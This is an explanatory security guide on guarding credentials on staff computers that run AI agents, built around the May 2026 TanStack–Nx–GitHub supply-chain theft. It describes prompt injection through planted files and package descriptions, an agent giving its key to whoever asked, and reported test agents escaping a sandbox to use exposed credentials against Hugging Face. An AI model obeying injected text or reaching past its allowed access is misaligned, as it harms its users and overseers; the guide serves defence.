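# Guardrails and incident response for organisations whose staff run AI agents with access to credentials

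## How an extension on one laptop can expose a whole organisation

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions by itself, such as running commands, editing files and calling online services. Staff now run agents on computers that hold their credentials, which are anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key, access token or logged-in browser session. Both staff and agents install extensions, which are third-party add-ons to the agent or to the editor it works in. A malicious extension can read those credentials and send them to a thief, who can then get into the organisation's systems as that member of staff. Organisations defend themselves with guardrails, which limit what an agent or extension can reach, and with incident response, which means stopping a break-in and replacing whatever it exposed.

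### TanStack, Nx and GitHub, May 2026

In May 2026 one theft of this kind spread through three organisations in a week. It began at TanStack, a collection of open-source tools for building web applications. Developers download these tools as packages (ready-made pieces of code) from npm, a public registry. On 11 May, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker who had gained access to TanStack's publishing system released 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages.

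One of them reached a contributor to Nx, a toolkit for managing large bodies of code. According to Hsu's *Postmortem*, Nx's own account of the incident, the contributor ran a routine install command at 20:43:01 in a project that did not belong to Nx, and the command fetched a TanStack package that was 77 minutes old. The project's settings included a release delay, which bars packages that new, but the contributor's version of the installer silently ignored it. The package ran a script that searched the machine for credentials. Among them was the token that kept the contributor's command-line tool logged in to GitHub, where Nx stores its code.

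Fifty seconds after the install began, the attacker used the stolen login to add a change to an Nx repository (a project's code and its history). The change carried the forged name of a trusted bot and was meant to extract the secrets that Nx's automated jobs use. The attacker then deleted records of job runs in bulk. News of the TanStack compromise came out a few hours later, but Nx did not realise it was affected because its internal repositories did not contain the bad packages. The attacker returned on 15 May with different software, and Nx's logs show the last use of the token at 00:04 on 16 May, a little over four days after the theft.

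On 18 May at 12:30 the attacker, logged in as the contributor, uploaded a malicious version of Nx Console to Microsoft's marketplace for its code editor, VS Code. Nx Console is a well-regarded extension with 2.2 million installs. At that time any core contributor could publish a new version without a second person's approval, and the upload passed Microsoft's automated checks. Three minutes later the same version went live on Open VSX, the independent marketplace that serves Cursor and other editors built on VS Code's open-source base.

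A routine email led to the poisoned extension's removal. Microsoft's marketplace notifies publishers of every upload, and at 12:36 the notice reached an Nx maintainer who was not expecting a release. The maintainer withdrew the version at 12:47, and Microsoft's system registered the removal at 12:48, after the copy had been up for 18 minutes. The copy stayed up for 36 minutes on Open VSX, which sends no such email and which the maintainer thought of only afterwards.

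That was long enough for the extension to reach a GitHub employee's computer. According to The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026), it fetched and ran a credential-stealing program within seconds of a developer opening any project. The program looked for GitHub and npm tokens, cloud keys, the private keys that open remote servers, the contents of an unlocked 1Password vault, and the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and sent what it found out of the machine by several channels. The thieves then used the stolen credentials to move through the automated systems that build and release software, and copied about 3,800 of GitHub's private repositories, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise*.

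The thieves were the first to give the figure of 3,800. In *Investigation update* (2026), GitHub's security chief, Alexis Wales, called it "directionally consistent" with the investigation so far. By 29 May, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) stated approximately 3,800 as fact. GitHub found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' repositories, though some internal repositories contained excerpts of customers' support conversations. GitHub detected the intrusion on 18 May, the day it happened, and immediately began replacing its most powerful secrets. But eight days later it had to ask every customer running its self-hosted product to install a new key for verifying updates. A criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the breach, and Infosecurity Magazine reported an advertisement offering the stolen code for $95,000.

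Microsoft counted 28 installs of the poisoned version, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 network addresses. Nx's own telemetry recorded about 6,000 activations, and its maintainers concluded that the true impact was "two orders of magnitude higher" than the marketplaces' figures, with thousands of affected users. As a headcount, 6,000 is probably too high, since an editor can start the same extension many times, but 28 is very likely too low. Hsu suspects that Microsoft's count leaves out updates. If so, it excludes the people most exposed, who already had Nx Console and whose editors fetched the new version automatically. Whatever the counts, Nx advised anyone who had automatic updates switched on during those minutes to assume they had been compromised.

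### What an agent does on a staff computer, and what people add to it

The stealing program in this chain looked for Claude Code's settings, but no published account describes an AI agent helping with the theft. The theft would have worked on a laptop without an agent. Agents still make a laptop more exposed, because they install software for their user, bring new types of extension, and store more credentials on the disk.

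Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent works in a loop. Palo Alto Networks describes this as receiving an objective, planning, acting through tools, evaluating the result and repeating until it meets the goal. If a developer asks an agent to find out why a test fails, the agent opens files, runs the test, reads the error, edits a line and runs the test again. It may install a missing package. When the test passes, it may send the change to GitHub using the developer's login, because that is the login on the machine. Agents for general office use have similarly broad access. Moltbot, an open-source assistant that people run on their own devices, accepts instructions through WhatsApp, Slack or Microsoft Teams. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly warned in The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026) that such agents can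 send messages on behalf of their users, execute tools and run commands.

People extend these agents in several ways, and the word "extension" here covers all of them:

- editor extensions, such as Nx Console, which add functions to the program in which a developer writes code and in which many agents also work;
- plugins, which add functions to the agent itself, often several in one bundle;
- skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for them;
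- MCP servers, programs that give an agent tools, for instance the ability to search a customer database or open a support ticket (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two);
- the packages that any of these pull in, which pull in further packages of their own.

People often forget the last item. The install command selected that version of the package automatically, so the Nx contributor never chose to install it, let alone to trust the attacker.

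An extension normally runs with all the rights of the logged-in user, because desktop operating systems grant permissions mainly to user accounts. When Alice starts a program, it can open any file that Alice can open. This protects Alice's files from Bob, who has another account on the same machine, but it does much less to protect the files of one of Alice's programs from another. An editor extension or a locally running MCP server is one more program that Alice has started, so it can read the file that holds her cloud key, even if it doesn't need the key.

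Hsu shows how little protects a secret from an extension. GitHub's command-line tool had written its token to a file in the contributor's home folder. Any program running under that account could read the file, have the tool print the token, or search the tool's memory while it ran. Nx never established which method the malware used.

A malicious extension without administrator rights can still reach credentials, which mostly sit in the user's own files and settings. On 29 October 2026 a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was in the Cursor editor's marketplace for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the hidden code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, with no click from the user, and tried to open the machine to remote login. That step needs administrator rights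 on most Macs and Windows machines, and the extension lacked them. But it still sent its operator the names of up to 40 settings that looked like keys, tokens or passwords. It did not send the values, but the names show an attacker which machines are worth attacking again.

### Why a copied token is enough

After a person logs in with a password and a confirmation on their phone, the service issues a token, a long string of characters that their software attaches to every later request. The service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, and covers what the request asks for, but it usually does not check who sent it. Engineers call this a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it.

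A thief with a copy of the token does not need the password or the second factor, because the service checked both before issuing the token and does not check them again for each request. A stronger login, such as one with a hardware key, makes it harder to obtain a new token by deception but does not protect one already stored in a file. Stronger logins have also changed what thieves look for. TrendAI, a security vendor, finds that as stolen passwords become less useful for logging in, credential thieves are turning to session tokens and login cookies, which still work against well-defended accounts.

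The damage a thief can do with a stolen bearer token depends on its permissions and its lifetime. Short-lived credentials expire within minutes or hours, while many keys for online services last until somebody revokes them. Often the working token is short-lived, but the computer also stores a refresh token, a long-lived token used only to obtain new short-lived ones. A thief who copies the refresh token gets most of the benefit of a permanent key. Gen Digital, another vendor, found both kinds of token in the local files of coding agents, next to the credentials for MCP servers and the history of the user's prompts, and found malware that already collects them. The prompt history also shows a thief which projects the person works on and what the tokens might open.

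The US standards agency NIST has drawn the same conclusion for agents. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports NIST's warning that static keys and long-lived bearer tokens do not prove who is presenting them. NIST wants agents' credentials to be issued on demand, restricted to the intended recipient, and valid only as long as the task requires.

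### What thieves do with the credentials

Some attackers want the organisation's code or data, as TeamPCP did. Others want more credentials, because each stolen publishing token lets them poison another package, which is how the TanStack theft led to the Nx theft and then the GitHub one. AI has made credential theft much quicker. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, describes a case from the second quarter of the year in which an attacker broke into one organisation's cloud account and set up a group of cooperating agents there. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to plan, build and run a mass credential-harvesting campaign in less than six hours. The agents ran the scanning, fixed technical faults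 and changed network addresses without a person stepping in, and the campaign took thousands of credentials from third parties.

Google's analysts also found an exposed server where criminals were using a live dashboard to sort and check more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. The checking matters more to defenders than the total, because an automated system can test a key soon after it arrives, leaving an organisation less time to cancel it. Thieves used to sell stolen passwords in bulk and leave buyers to find out which still worked.

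Keys to paid AI models have their own market because whoever holds one can run up charges on someone else's account. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*, which covers Google's follow-up report of November 2026, describes underground shops that send customers' requests through a pool of stolen credentials and charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (the units of text AI companies bill by, not access tokens). Incident responders at Google's Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and, in the worst case, $1 million in total. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found resellers offering discounts of 70% to 90%.

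Attackers also use stolen model access in further attacks. Anthropic (2026) describes an activist hacker who used stolen keys to sustain a campaign against several victims. Stealing a key can be very simple. An attacker found an unprotected agent dashboard at METR, an AI research organisation, asked the agent for its model provider key, received it, and used it for about three weeks. METR valued the consumed credit at about $600,000.

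### Three routes to harm

Credentials on a laptop with an agent can do harm by three routes, and a control that closes one may leave the others open.

The first is the malicious extension, which can steal without involving the agent. Nx Console and the tampered Claude Code extension were genuine products with malicious code added. Moltbot had no VS Code extension, so in January 2026 criminals published a fake one that gave them remote control of the machine. Malicious extensions are harder to spot when they do what they advertise, because a reviewer who tries them out finds nothing wrong. The Hacker News' *Malicious VS Code AI Extensions with 1.5 Million Installs* (2026) describes two AI coding assistants that worked as promised while copying every file the user opened to servers in China.

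An agent that has not been tampered with can also do the damage if someone misleads it through prompt injection, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written to make the agent act against its user's wishes. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a file or web page as one stream of text, and can treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described a plain text file in a Downloads folder, written to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package (*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, 2026). According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the group TeamPCP targeted the same weakness by doctoring the descriptions of open-source packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious ones to developers.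 Both attacks aimed to get malicious software installed, but the same technique could make an agent send out a file or use a login it already has.

An agent can also use a credential nobody meant it to use, without any attacker involved, if the credential gets it past something blocking its goal. The clearest example comes from a laboratory. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that in July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and used exposed credentials and software flaws to get into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over the incident, and the company rejects the allegations. Agents under test in a laboratory are quite different from an assistant on an accountant's laptop, but staff laptops also have plenty of exposed credentials.

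The table lists the main controls for each route. An allowlist permits only the items on it and blocks everything else. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach.

| Control | Malicious extension | Agent misled by prompt injection | Agent using an unintended credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlists and release delays for extensions | Can stop the code from arriving | Help only if the injected text asks for an installation | No effect |
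| Keeping secrets where agent and extensions cannot read them | Leaves little to copy | Stops the agent from giving a secret away, but not from misusing access it has | Removes the temptation |
| A separate, narrower identity for the agent | Shrinks what the agent's own tokens open; the person's tokens stay as they were | Caps the damage | Caps the damage, unless the agent finds a broader credential |
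| A sandbox around the agent | Works only on extensions that run inside it | Limits what the agent can read and where it can send it | Limits which credentials and systems it can reach |
| Monitoring | Can catch a stolen secret in use from a strange place | Harder, because requests come from the right machine under the right name | Harder, for the same reason |
| Revoking and replacing credentials | Essential | Necessary if a secret left the machine | Ends the access, but does not undo what the agent did |

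Organisations tend to overlook the fourth row. A sandbox around an agent's commands usually does not enclose the editor in which the agent runs, so an editor extension such as Nx Console runs outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. An organisation that has carefully confined its agents may therefore have done nothing to block the route by which GitHub lost its code. Relying only on strict control over installation is just as easy a mistake. It would probably have kept out the poisoned Nx Console, but it does not stop an agent from picking up an administrator's key from a forgotten settings file. A scan of the laptop would then find nothing, because no malware was involved.

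## Listing the agents, extensions and credentials on staff computers

An organisation can't withdraw a forgotten administrator key until somebody finds it, so the work begins with an inventory of the agents on each computer, the extensions each agent has loaded, and the credentials those programs can read. Agents come first because each keeps its settings, logins and session records in its own folders, where many of the credentials turn up.

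### Agents and their extensions

*IDE & AI Agents*, part of StepSecurity's product documentation, divides the inventory into five layers: coding tools (agents and editors), editor extensions, agent plugins, MCP servers and skills. StepSecurity says most organisations that look find agents they did not know about. It sells inventory software and gives no figures, but the claim is easy to believe because a developer can often install an agent with one command and no administrator rights.

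Suppose a developer installs the Cursor editor and Claude Code, adds an extension to Cursor, connects Cursor's agent to the company's ticketing system through an MCP server, and gives Claude Code a plugin that includes a skill and another MCP server. The inventory should list all seven items and note that the skill and the second MCP server came with the plugin, because deleting only that server leaves the plugin installed.

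Each entry should record the item's version, publisher and source, and whether it is switched on. For skills, it should also record a fingerprint of the contents, because two laptops can hold different versions of a skill under the same name. For MCP servers, it should record whether the server runs on the laptop or elsewhere, because a remote server receives data from the agent. StepSecurity suggests reviewing plugins from local folders and unlisted web addresses first.

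A search for extensions has to cover every project folder as well as the user's home folder, because a project can switch on extensions of its own. Anthropic documents several levels of settings for Claude Code: those the organisation deploys, those of the user, and those inside a project's folder, where a file called .mcp.json lists the project's MCP servers. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* explains that a developer who copies a project to a laptop inherits its Claude Code settings, and that any contributor who can change the code can change the settings too. Somebody has to repeat the search, because the next update to a project may add a new server.

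Free tools can do much of this. *Bumblebee*, from the AI search company Perplexity, reads the records that package installers, editors and agents keep on disk and combines them into one list. It never runs the installers. Perplexity made it read-only so that a scan could not accidentally set off malware, according to *Perplexity Bumblebee Shakes Loose Hidden Threats on Dev Desktops*. It does not monitor running machines, so its list is only as current as the last scan.

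### Where the credentials are

Credentials on a laptop with an agent tend to collect in five places:

- settings files, above all the ones that list an agent's MCP servers;
- environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts;
- the saved logins of command-line tools for code hosting, cloud services and package publishing;
- browser sessions;
- the agent's own transcripts (stored records of its sessions) and memory files.

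Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) compares where 14 AI tools keep their credentials. MCP settings are the worst case in the comparison, because one file can hold working tokens for code, chat, cloud and a database, and a thief who reads that file gets them all.

The same tool can store its login differently on different machines. Claude Code puts its login in the system's encrypted password store on a Mac, but in a plain text file on Linux and Windows. Only the file's owner can read it on Linux, but a malicious extension runs under the owner's account, so it can read the file too. VS Code offers its extensions an encrypted store, which protects credentials if the disk is stolen, but Netwrix points out that any program running under the same account can get the key. The inventory therefore has to record where each credential is and which programs can read it.

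Transcripts are easy to overlook because nobody puts secrets in them on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Claude directory*, Claude Code saves its transcripts as plain text, including whatever passes through the agent's tools. If the agent opens a file containing a password, the transcript will contain the password too. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and an organisation can shorten that to one day or turn transcripts off. The automatic deletion doesn't cover the agent's memory files or, by default, sessions from Claude's desktop app. Netwrix found that another agent, Cursor, lets every account on the machine read its conversation logs.

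Memory files can be worse than transcripts, since an agent writes them to be kept. Hudson Rock's *AI Agents’ Most Downloaded Skill Is Discovered to Be an Infostealer* (2026) gives an example, probably with made-up details, from ClawdBot, an assistant later renamed Moltbot. A user asks the agent to save remote-access settings, and it writes the company's VPN address and password into a memory file, beside a note about which system the user needs to reach by nine in the morning.

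Saved permissions can also contain credentials. When a user picks "allow always" for a command, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any key typed into it, in a settings file in the project folder. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes a check of about 46,500 packages on the npm registry. Developers had published that settings file by mistake in 428 of them, and 33 of the files contained credentials, including GitHub tokens and an npm username and password.

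An inventory can use a secret scanner to find such copies. Willison (2026) released a small one for agent transcripts, *scan-for-secrets 0.1*, which searches a folder for keys the user supplies, including the altered forms that keys take inside data files. It can't find a secret that nobody supplied, so it works best after the main list exists. That list should hold the name and location of each credential but never its value, so that someone who steals the list doesn't also get the credentials.

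### How often secrets reach agent files

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, partly blames setup guides, many of which recommend pasting keys straight into the file. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* supports this, reporting that 48% of 19,402 MCP servers recommended keeping secrets in a .env file, which is also plain text. The main alternative was to write them directly into the settings.

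GitGuardian also analysed data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through npm packages in November 2025 and uploaded what it stole to GitHub. The data from 6,943 machines contained 33,185 different secrets in nearly 295,000 copies, or about nine copies of each, so deleting a key from one file rarely removes it. The sample doesn't represent staff laptops well, though, because 59% of the machines were build runners, the shared computers that compile and test software.

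Skills are another way for secrets to spread. For *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills listed on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, on 12 February 2026. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed these 17,022 skills to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated environment containing fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times with a malicious instruction planted in the material the skill would read. They monitored the network, the disk and the printed output for the fake credentials. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the original sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 leaked credentials through carelessness.

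Debugging output made up 1,007 of the 1,371 flaws in the careless skills. Typically, a developer prints a token to check that a skill works and forgets to delete the line before publishing. This does little harm in an ordinary program, but an agent captures what its programs print and passes it to the model. The token then enters the conversation, where an attacker can use a planted instruction to extract it. In Claude Code, it also ends up in the transcript. Another 107 skills had secrets written into their code, which mostly endangers the author rather than the person who installs the skill. Only 68 skills sent credentials to an attacker.

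The 3.1% is a share of skills, not installations, so it does not give the chance that a particular laptop has a leaky one. It comes from a single marketplace, and the code analysis could not follow a secret from one variable to another, so the researchers probably missed some leaks. The most important finding for an inventory is that 76.3% of the cases came to light only when a reviewer read a skill's written instructions together with its code, so a tool that checks only code will miss many of them.

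### Unapproved agents and personal machines

An inventory covers only the machines an organisation can inspect. The METR key that thieves used for three weeks was on a researcher's personal cloud server. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), published the month before the theft, describes controls on METR's own computers, with logins that work only from preapproved devices, an allowlist of programs, and a dedicated browser profile with its own allowlist of extensions. But a key for an AI model is a bearer token, so rules about devices no longer protect it once somebody copies it to a machine outside the organisation. METR (2026) responded by clarifying and expanding its policy on putting company credentials or data on outside devices, and by requiring a security review before a researcher puts an application on the public internet.

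Banning agents would be simpler, but it can move them to computers the organisation doesn't control. A ban removes agent logins, transcripts and plugins from managed computers, where an administrator can check that it holds. But people who find agents useful can run them on a home laptop or a rented server and copy over whatever keys the work needs, and the organisation can neither list those keys nor wipe the machine. A ban also leaves editor extensions in place, and the poisoned Nx Console extension did not need an agent.

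The choice between banning agents and approving a few depends mainly on whether staff will obey a ban. They may do so in a small team that handles very sensitive material and has little use for agents. Most software teams are unlikely to, and a short list of approved agents, allowed only on company machines, gives the organisation something it can inspect. The organisation should not punish staff for what they report in the first inventory, because staff who expect punishment will leave out the agents that matter.

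### A sample laptop with twelve credentials

A hypothetical developer uses a coding agent and has twelve credentials on their laptop. That is an ordinary number. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) found that 44% of the machines Shai-Hulud 2 stole credentials from held more than ten. The table ranks the developer's twelve credentials by the damage a thief could do with each.

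| Rank | Credential | What it opens | How long it lasts | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open password-manager session | Every password the developer can see, including the team's shared ones | Until the vault locks | The developer or an administrator, but copied passwords still work |
| 2 | Permanent cloud key | Servers and stored data in the production account | No expiry | Cloud administrator |
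| 3 | GitHub token, saved by the command-line tool | Write access to 60 repositories | No fixed expiry; ends after a year without use | The developer, or anyone who has the token itself |
| 4 | SSH key (a private key file for logging in to remote systems) | The code in the same 60 repositories | No fixed expiry; ends after a year without use | The developer; in some GitHub plans, an organisation owner can block it |
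| 5 | Package-publishing token | New versions of the company's public packages | Up to 90 days | The developer |
| 6 | Kubernetes configuration | The system that runs the company's applications, and the secrets they use | One year, the life of the certificate inside | Cluster administrator, by removing its permissions |
| 7 | Production database password | Customer records | Until somebody changes it | Database administrator |
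| 8 | Temporary cloud session | The same account as the permanent cloud key | One hour by default, 12 at most | Cloud administrator |
| 9 | Coding agent's login with refresh token | Past conversations and the services connected to the agent | About an hour for the working token; until revoked for the refresh token | The developer |
| 10 | Chat token | Messages and files | Until revoked | Chat administrator |
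| 11 | Company AI model key | Paid use of AI models | Until revoked | Administrator of the AI account |
| 12 | Payment test key, in a project file | Pretend payments | Until revoked | Administrator of the payment account |

The order is a judgement, and another organisation would change it; a hospital, for example, might put the database password first. The password is seventh here because the database accepts connections only from the company's own network, so a thief elsewhere would also need access to that network. The open vault is first because it leads to accounts that have no other trace on the laptop.

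The gap between the two cloud credentials comes from how long they last, since both open the same things. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, sets no expiry on permanent keys, and it reports that exposed long-term credentials are the most common way into the accounts its incident team investigates. A temporary session lasts one hour unless the customer chooses longer, so it often expires before a thief can do much. The standard procedure for ending a session early cuts off everyone currently working under the same role, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*.

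The GitHub token and the SSH key also give access to the same code, so an organisation that revokes only the token leaves the thief able to copy and change it. GitHub lists the two separately. Organisation owners can't directly revoke the type of token that the command-line tool saves, though they can deny the tool access to the organisation. Anyone who has the text of a stolen token can submit it to be revoked, without logging in.

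These details change quickly, as the publishing token shows. GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced that a person who logs in to npm now gets a two-hour session. Developers who automate publishing can still create a token that lasts up to 90 days and skips the second login factor, and the sample laptop has one of these. Since July, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), such a token can no longer create other tokens or add a package maintainer. It can still publish a malicious version of a package, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that from January 2027 a person will have to approve each release with a second factor.

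Some credentials matter because they give access to other credentials or systems. GitGuardian traced about 28% of secret leaks to places outside code repositories, such as chat and ticketing tools, so a thief with the chat token would start by searching the messages for passwords. Netwrix argues that the agent's login gives access to the MCP servers connected to it, which may include the database or the chat system. The main risk from a stolen AI model key is the charges a thief could run up, since the key gives no access to company data. The payment test key can't move real money.

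### Deciding who may hold what

A ranked list shows which credentials are dangerous, but it doesn't settle which of them a given person should have. METR handles this by sorting credentials together with the data they open, in four levels:

1. Published material, such as released evaluation results.
2. Generic model access: unpublished results that involve only public AI models, and the keys to those models.
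3. Sensitive model access: results from private models or with a model's hidden reasoning, and keys to private models, to hidden reasoning or to models without the usual safeguards.
4. Highly sensitive information, such as how an AI company designs and trains its models, release dates, and internal incidents.

METR keeps the first two levels easy to use and puts barriers around the upper two. Only the researchers evaluating a private model can run it and see its answers. This limited the damage from the personal cloud server. Its owner had no access to the third or fourth level, so the thief got a key to public models only.

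The levels work only if data is stored at the level its label gives. In May 2026 METR learned that a database meant for the second level also contained some results from the third, and that a software fault let outsiders read unpublished records. METR believes no attacker found them. An inventory needs to check what each data store actually holds as well as what it is meant to hold.

An ordinary company would write its own levels. On the sample laptop, the payment test key and the AI model key would be at the second level, and any developer who needs them could keep them. The permanent cloud key and the production database password would be at the fourth level, and should not be on a laptop that runs agents and their extensions.

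## Controlling which extensions are installed and updated

Even after the most dangerous credentials are moved off a laptop, every extension on it can still reach the rest, so an organisation also has to decide which extensions to allow. It needs separate rules for editors, agents and package managers, because each has its own installer and ignores the others' rules. For example, a developer whose npm settings block newly released packages can still receive a new VS Code extension minutes after its release.

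### Allowlists

VS Code allows all extensions by default, but it has supported an allowlist since the end of 2024. An administrator deploys the list through the system that manages company computers, and users cannot override it. Each entry names a publisher, an extension, or particular versions of an extension. VS Code blocks the installation of anything else and disables unlisted extensions that are already on the machine.

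Claude Code needs its own lists in the settings that the organisation deploys. One covers the MCP servers the agent may start, and another covers the marketplaces from which it may install plugins. A rule for an MCP server can match its name, the command that starts it, or its web address. Matching by name is weak, because whoever adds a server can call it anything, including "github". Skills are harder to control because a skill is only a folder, which a user or an agent can copy into place without an installer. The fingerprints in the inventory may be the only sign that this has happened.

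An allowlist works best against impostors. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* describes a developer who lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency in 2025 after adding an extension called "Solidity Language" to Cursor. The extension copied the logo and description of a genuine one for the Solidity programming language, and it ranked fourth in Open VSX's search results, ahead of the genuine one in eighth. After its removal, another fake appeared under the genuine extension's exact name, showing about two million downloads. Its publisher's name had a capital "I" in place of a lower-case "l", and the two letters look identical in Cursor's font. An allowlist compares the characters themselves, so it would detect a substitution that few people would spot.

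The list does not protect against an attacker who gains control of an approved publisher's releases, as happened with Nx Console. In November 2026 a credential stealer was found in two releases of Microsoft's official agent framework for Python, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 22 November. Publishers also leak their tokens by accident. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, reported in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that developers had left publishing tokens in public code, and that an attacker could have used a small number of them to change genuine extensions.

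The same extension name can also belong to different publishers in different marketplaces. Editors built on VS Code's code used to recommend some extensions that did not exist on Open VSX, so anybody could register those names there. The security company Koi registered the name of a PostgreSQL extension and published a harmless placeholder, which was installed more than 500 times, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*. The editor makers and the Eclipse Foundation have since closed the gap. An organisation whose staff use both VS Code and Cursor should still check that every name on its list belongs to the same publisher in both marketplaces.

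### A private catalogue

A private catalogue is an organisation's own store of approved extensions and packages, which staff computers install from instead of the public marketplace. Companies have long run private package servers, and one line in the settings of npm or pip (the Python installer) points a computer to one. Microsoft offers a private marketplace for VS Code to some business customers. For Claude Code, a plugin marketplace is a code repository containing a list of plugins, so an organisation can keep its own and block all others.

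An allowlist controls only an extension's name, while a catalogue also controls its file. If a public marketplace starts serving a poisoned version, the organisation's copy stays the same until somebody replaces it. The catalogue also records which computer downloaded which version. Nx had no such record for Nx Console, so nobody could say how many computers had received the poisoned version.

Many package servers protect less than their owners think because, by default, they often fetch whatever a laptop requests from the public registry, including poisoned packages, and keep a copy. To guard against this, the server needs its own approval step or a delay before it offers new releases. It also has to be hard to alter, since anyone who can write to it can send malicious code to every laptop that installs from it.

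### Fixed versions and checksums

A software project usually states a range of acceptable versions for each package, and the installer picks one from the range, often the newest. A lock file records one exact version of each package and a checksum, a short code computed from the package's contents that changes if anyone alters them. npm and pnpm write lock files automatically, but an ordinary install command may update them. The stricter commands, `npm ci` and `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile`, install exactly what the lock file lists and stop if it doesn't match the project's stated ranges.

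Editors and agents offer less thorough controls. VS Code's allowlist can fix an extension's version but does not store a checksum. A Claude Code plugin marketplace can tie a plugin to one exact state of its source code, much as a checksum would. Many setup guides for MCP servers give a start command without a version number, which downloads whatever version is newest at the time, so users often have to add the number themselves.

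A checksum proves that a file has not changed since the checksum was recorded, so it can reveal a swapped file but not one that was malicious from the start. Proof of origin also fails to rule out malicious code. npm can attach a signed record of which build system produced a package, and all 84 malicious TanStack versions carried a valid one because the attacker had published through TanStack's own system. Hsu concludes that users had no way to tell these versions from genuine releases and that their only defence was to wait before installing.

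### Automatic updates and the release delay

VS Code updates extensions automatically by default. Turning this off would have protected most Nx Console users, since the malicious version reached only people who installed or updated during a short period. Pinning versions in the allowlist has the same effect and is harder for a user to undo. Either way, someone has to apply updates on a schedule, or the extensions will keep their known flaws.

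A release delay automates the scheduling. The table compares three delays with how long each malicious version described so far stayed available, except for the TanStack package, where it uses the package's age when the Nx contributor installed it.

| Malicious version | Time | One-hour delay | One-day delay | Seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx Console on Microsoft's marketplace | 18 minutes | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
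| Nx Console on Open VSX | 36 minutes | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| TanStack package | 77 minutes | Lets it in | Stops it | Stops it |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor | 11 hours 8 minutes | Lets it in | Stops it | Stops it |

A one-day delay would have been enough to block all four malicious releases. Seven days is 15 times as long as the Cursor case lasted and hundreds of times as long as the 18- and 36-minute cases. The other six days allow for malware that takes longer to find, but four cases that came to light quickly cannot show how often that extra time matters. Hsu writes that any delay above zero would have blocked the TanStack package, but a one-hour delay would have ended 17 minutes too early.

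A delay works only if somebody else discovers the problem during the wait. It would have done little against the two AI coding assistants that sent users' files to China, because they reached 1.5 million installs before anyone exposed them. Some problems would still be found even if every organisation waited, because security companies scan new packages without waiting for someone to be harmed, and maintainers can notice problems themselves. A maintainer reading a routine email caught the problem with Nx Console.

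#### Why the delay did not protect the Nx contributor

The project the contributor was working on had a seven-day delay on new releases in its settings file, but it also fixed its installer, pnpm, at version 10.14. pnpm has supported the delay only since version 10.16, so 10.14 ignored the setting without a warning and installed the 77-minute-old package. The malware ran again when the contributor repeated the install command 51 minutes later.

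Hsu recommends requiring pnpm 10.16 or later and making the automated build fail if it finds an older one. That would not have protected this contributor, whose laptop ran the malware before any code reached a build server. It is better to test on the laptop, where an administrator can try to install a package version published in the last few hours and confirm that the installer blocks it. The test has to run inside projects too, because a project can select its own version of the installer, as this one did.

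The delay is also easy to set wrongly because installers measure it in different units. pnpm uses minutes, npm uses days, and Bun, a newer installer, uses seconds. A setting of 10080 therefore means a week in pnpm, more than 27 years in npm, and less than three hours in Bun. Someone will soon notice the mistake in npm, but the one in Bun will probably go unnoticed.

#### The cost of waiting, and an exception rule

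Delaying updates also delays security fixes. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 15 November cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as saying that a working attack may follow within days of a flaw becoming public, or occasionally within minutes or hours. A week later, Help Net Security reported that Google had found at least one operation that turns a new patch into a working attack with no human involved.

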